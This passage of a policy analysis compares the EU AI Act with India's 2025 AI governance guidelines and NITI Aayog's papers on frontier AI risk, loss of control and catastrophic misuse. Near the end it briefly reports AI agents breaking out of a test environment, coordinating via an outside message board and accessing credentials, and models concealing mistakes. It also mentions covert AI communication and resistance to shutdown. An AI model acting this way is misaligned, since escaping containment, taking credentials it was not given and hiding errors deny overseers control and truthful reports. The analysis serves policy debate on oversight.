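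In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments resolved to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They would build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop risk-based policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They set no deadline for the policies and no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and they assigned no institution to check compliance. Approaches could differ according to "national circumstances", so a government could issue only voluntary guidance and still keep its commitments.

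India endorsed the declaration's assessment of AI risk but is not listed in a more practical statement on testing from the second day of the summit. In that statement by the summit's chair, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU joined ten AI companies in recognising the importance of working together on safety testing. China is not listed either. None of the ten companies is Indian, and the statement refers to governments and the developers "within their countries", which may explain India's absence. Yet a country that imports frontier models has at least as much interest in the test results as one that makes them.

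### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Frontier risk became less central at the later summits. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the theme was still safety in Seoul in 2024, but moved to "action" in Paris in 2025 and the spread of AI in New Delhi in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and India. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls it non-binding. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), with 92 endorsers, contains nothing about frontier models, control or catastrophe, and does not use the word "risk". Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", whereas the New Delhi text says only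 that it "remains important" to deepen understanding of "the potential security aspects". Its remedies include "industry-led voluntary measures". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of being shut out by cost, regulation or unsuitable products. India had good reason to speak for countries in that position, and experts did discuss safety at the summit. But if the summit succeeds in widening access to capable models, more people could misuse them, which makes the subject India's text left out more pressing.

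### Were NITI Aayog's papers unusual for their time?

The 2018 and 2021 papers were typical in not addressing loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The OECD's original text, the G20's version of it and UNESCO's Recommendation don't address them either. This is a small sample, with only two independent cases, because the G20 borrowed from the OECD. Many governments had to agree on each text, and such negotiations tend to remove whatever some delegations find far-fetched. NITI Aayog, as a national think tank, had more freedom. It also had access to these ideas, since it had pointed to OpenAI's charter in 2018.

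Part 1 expressly excludes AGI, whereas neither the OECD Principles nor the UNESCO Recommendation is confined to narrow AI. The OECD acknowledged in 2019 that future applications of AI "may be hard to foresee", and UNESCO left its definition open. When general-purpose models arrived, the OECD could treat them as already covered and add the provisions it lacked. NITI Aayog would first have to withdraw its statement limiting what its principles cover.

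Part 1 has the merit of stating openly that it does not deal with AGI, whereas a reader of UNESCO's text might suppose that "human oversight" covers the subject. NITI Aayog had also written more about general AI in its 2018 strategy than the OECD or UNESCO did in their texts, though it wrote as a prospective sponsor of the research.

The OECD and NITI Aayog differ more in how they followed up on their principles. In 2019 the OECD instructed its digital policy committee to report on the Recommendation within five years, and that report led to the clause on overriding and decommissioning. NITI Aayog had proposed a custodian to keep its principles up to date, but in its autumn 2025 papers it turned to growth and jobs. By then India had been a party to the Bletchley Declaration for almost two years. Common practice at the time can excuse the omissions in NITI Aayog's 2018 and 2021 papers, but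 not those in the 2025 papers.

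## The EU AI Act and India's 2025 guidelines

The governments at Bletchley identified the dangers of frontier AI but left each country to decide how to respond. The EU imposed duties on developers through a binding law. India chose voluntary guidelines, and its officials have spent much of 2026 reconsidering that choice.

### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission's April 2021 draft, the version NITI Aayog described in Part 2, sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines, and most other AI faced no new rules. A company that trained a large language model and sold it without specifying a use would have had almost no obligations, because the strict requirements applied only once someone turned the model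 into a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool.

EU governments proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed its own for "foundation models" in June 2023. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate uses and leave model developers to codes of conduct, much as some in Indian industry argue now. The December 2023 deal, reached five weeks after Bletchley, largely rejected their position. It gave general-purpose models their own chapter and kept the original classification of AI systems by use. A hiring tool and the model it is built on therefore come under separate rules.

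### Systemic risk and the duties attached to it

The strictest rules in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as large-scale risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Like Bletchley's definition, this one is relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the models it covers change as AI advances.

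The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take just under twelve days to do that many. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training ends. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce a model that is good at hacking with far fewer operations. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it because of the model's capabilities or number of users.

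The developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft

Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control". It lists risks in more detail than the declaration, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital creates no legal duty, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so a developer could hardly argue that "systemic risk" means only bias.

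The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for complying with the articles. Signing is voluntary but is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must assess each model with systemic risk for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds that level. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

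These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The 2026 amendments, which began as the Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal, mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Most of these rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. The amendments leave the four duties in place. The rules on models, which were added late, have thus taken effect before most of the rules on high-risk uses, which were in the Commission's first draft.

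Even so, the Act does not require developers to get a licence or other permission to release a model, and they make the first judgement about its dangers themselves. The duties are also tied to the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### India's guidelines and NITI Aayog's part in them

A committee that MeitY appointed in July 2025 wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines. Its chair was Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. NITI Aayog contributed through two of the eleven people named in the text released by the Press Information Bureau, distinguished fellow Debjani Ghosh and non-resident fellow Amlan Mohanty. Ghosh had also served on the smaller group behind an earlier draft, which drew more than 2,500 public submissions.

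The committee did not build on NITI Aayog's seven principles, however. It adapted seven "sutras" from a Reserve Bank of India committee's report of August 2025 on AI in finance:

1. Trust is the Foundation
2. People First
3. Innovation over Restraint
4. Fairness and Equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by Design
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Even with two NITI Aayog fellows on it, the committee took another institution's list as the starting point.

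The third sutra has no counterpart in NITI Aayog's papers. The committee wrote that, "all other things being equal", responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint". Read literally, this applies only when other considerations are balanced, so it would not apply to a model that could disable a power grid. But it puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to hold a model back.

Unlike Part 1, the guidelines are not confined to narrow AI. The committee noted that some experts expect AI to outperform people in scientific research and creative work within a decade, and asked what this would mean for governance. It sorted the risks into six categories:

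| Risk category | The committee's description or examples |
|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Deepfakes and other misinformation, "trojan attacks using AI tools", poisoned models or data, "adversarial inputs in critical infrastructure" |
| Bias and discrimination | Employment decisions based on inaccurate data |
| Transparency failures | Using personal data to develop AI without consent |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration, geopolitical instability and regulatory change that disrupt the AI supply chain |
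| Loss of control | "Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety" |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons |

"Systemic risk" means something different in India's 2025 guidelines than in the EU AI Act. An Indian company could assess every systemic risk the guidelines list without considering what its model can do.

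The entry on loss of control is an advance on NITI Aayog's papers, and the committee also discussed the subject in a separate passage. It wrote that AI systems can evolve "in ways that are difficult to fully predict", and recommended that people be able to review and override their outputs at critical decision points. For systems too fast for human review, it suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. Its example was high-speed share trading, which involves a narrow system with an obvious off switch. Elsewhere the committee came closer to the risks of frontier AI, warning that advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating and "cause disruptive loss of control". Its remedies were monitoring, audit trails and human oversight. It did not ask developers to test whether a model resists being shut down.

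The closest the committee came to describing catastrophic misuse was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which it placed under national security. It did not mention biological or chemical weapons in any of its six categories.

### Why India chose not to legislate

The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, given its assessment of the risks. India would regulate applications through each sector's existing regulators and leave the underlying technology alone, which was roughly the EU's position in April 2021.

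The committee justified this by arguing that existing laws already cover many harms. For instance, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the penal code. An annex lists seven harms, from sexual images of children to discrimination in hiring, with the laws that apply to each. All seven are ordinary harms with an identifiable offender, and the committee described the list as illustrative. The list is good evidence that India does not need a new law against deepfakes, but it has little bearing on frontier risk.

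The committee also wanted a national risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", drawing on a database to which companies would report incidents without fear of penalties. It wanted regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they found them necessary. This is a sensible way to rank harms that happen often, but the database would contain no reports of harms that have never happened, including some frontier risks.

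The committee left open the possibility of making voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured, and its long-term plan included new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities". In its February 2026 summary, the Press Information Bureau acknowledged that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to run the system under the government's principal scientific adviser, with a panel of experts to brief it on new capabilities and risks. NITI Aayog would be a member and give strategic advice. The government then created the AI Governance and Economic Group, which has NITI Aayog as a member but is chaired by the IT minister. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that by the end of April 2026 the group was preparing to push for a unified legal framework that would cover developers of large language models.

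### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute does

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, was to be the technical arm of this system. The committee asked it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The committee also wanted research to continue under the IndiaAI Mission on reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining decisions and making models "unlearn" data. This research is useful to Indian users but would not establish whether a model can hack into a bank.

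Signs of frontier work at the institute are hard to find. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), from September, describes the institute's field as safety testing, standards and evaluation but cites no model that the institute has tested. A week later, the opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) in the Hindustan Times called for an institute that India officially already has. When India obtained a frontier model for security work in November, the model went to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. This evidence suggests that the institute mainly sponsors and coordinates research. The guidelines give it no power to demand access to a model.

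### One restricted model under both regimes

Suppose a developer offers a new model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

If some of those organisations are in the EU and training passed the threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission. Under the Code of Practice, the developer must test how well the model can find and exploit flaws, and judge whether its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. These safeguards include limiting access and protecting the model from theft, since anyone with a stolen copy could bypass the list of approved users. If somebody used the model to cause serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the developer would have two days to report it. The Commission could run its own tests and order the model's withdrawal.

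In April 2026, however, the Commission did not yet have those powers. A developer that supplied nobody in the EU might have had no obligations to the Commission. The Act also would not have given a European hospital the right to use the model to defend itself.

Under India's guidelines, the same developer would be expected to publish a transparency report on the risks to Indian society and give the sensitive parts to regulators in confidence, but it could decline without penalty. The guidelines give nobody the power to order a test or delay a release. CERT-In's 2022 directions are binding and require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours. That deadline is shorter than the European code's, but it applies to organisations that suffer an attack, whereas the code requires the model's developer to report.

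NITI Aayog's seven principles would not apply to the model at all, since it is not narrow AI.

India responded to Mythos by negotiating for access. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said in July that India was talking to the United States about joining Anthropic's programme for defenders, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). He estimated that India could do 60 to 70% of the security testing with models it already had. CERT-In had access by early November. IT ministry sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) promised a slow start, so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The negotiations got India a defensive tool that the EU Act could not have supplied, but access came seven months after the model was announced and was at the discretion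 of others.

### Answers to the four questions

| Question | EU AI Act | India AI Governance Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Yes, with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, but with no separate rules for the most capable models |
| Loss of control | Yes, in recital 110 and by name in the Code of Practice | Yes, by name, as one of six risk categories |
| Catastrophic misuse | Yes, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | In part: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
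| Duty to act | Yes, on developers, with fines | None that is binding; recommends human oversight and other safeguards |

### The Indian argument over binding rules

By the summer of 2026 officials were less sure that India could do without an AI law. Krishnan said in July that existing laws had met the first challenges of AI but that India might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Later reports described AI agents that had broken out of a test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models concealing mistakes.

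Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier AI needs a regulator "with actual teeth". He said it should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release, while low-risk applications stay under voluntary standards. He considers an industry body without such powers little more than a forum. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks, tiered access to powerful systems and mandatory incident reporting. Ravindran is apparently the same person who chaired the committee that drafted India's voluntary guidelines. If so, he was calling for a mandatory measure within a year of the guidelines.

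Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of the company TalentiFi-X, opposed a blanket law. He argued that India overwhelmingly deploys other countries' models, and that such a law would burden start-ups that had no part in training those models. He would keep rules voluntary for models and make them binding for deployment in areas such as credit, hiring and insurance. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India.

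The ministry tends towards the same view. Ministry sources told the Free Press Journal that regulators can be strict in critical sectors, "but if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". The telecom regulator had just proposed that operators set up AI safety committees and report serious incidents.

Mangalwedhe is right about the burden on start-ups, but a law can spare them, as the EU Act does, by applying its heaviest duties only to the developers of the most capable models. His position is weaker on misuse, because rules on deployment would not reach a criminal abroad who attacks India with a foreign model. Padmanabhuni's regulator could keep a model off the Indian market, but that would not stop anyone from using it against India, and an American company might simply not offer it there.

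The two men largely agree on independent testing. Mangalwedhe also considers the ability to test systems more urgent than another set of principles, and Kulkarni argued similarly in Business Standard in August, pointing to Britain's AI Security Institute. Padmanabhuni added that tests should reflect Indian languages, accents and castes, which foreign developers are unlikely to do well. Testing for hacking ability or resistance to shutdown requires early access to the model, which India has no legal means of obtaining. This is one reason to take seriously the economist Nitin Desai's proposal, in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), that India should first seek a global agreement to keep AI under human control. Such an agreement could include access for testers, though it would take years to negotiate.

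On 8 October, Vaishnaw said that AI must be regulated, according to the headline of Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He was more cautious about how to regulate it. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he asked for a consultation paper on "safety related to AI use", focused on deepfakes and gave industry the primary responsibility for tackling the risks. These proposals would have fitted the 2025 guidelines. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY has since held the paper back because of developments in advanced models, so the final version may have to deal with the models as well as their uses.
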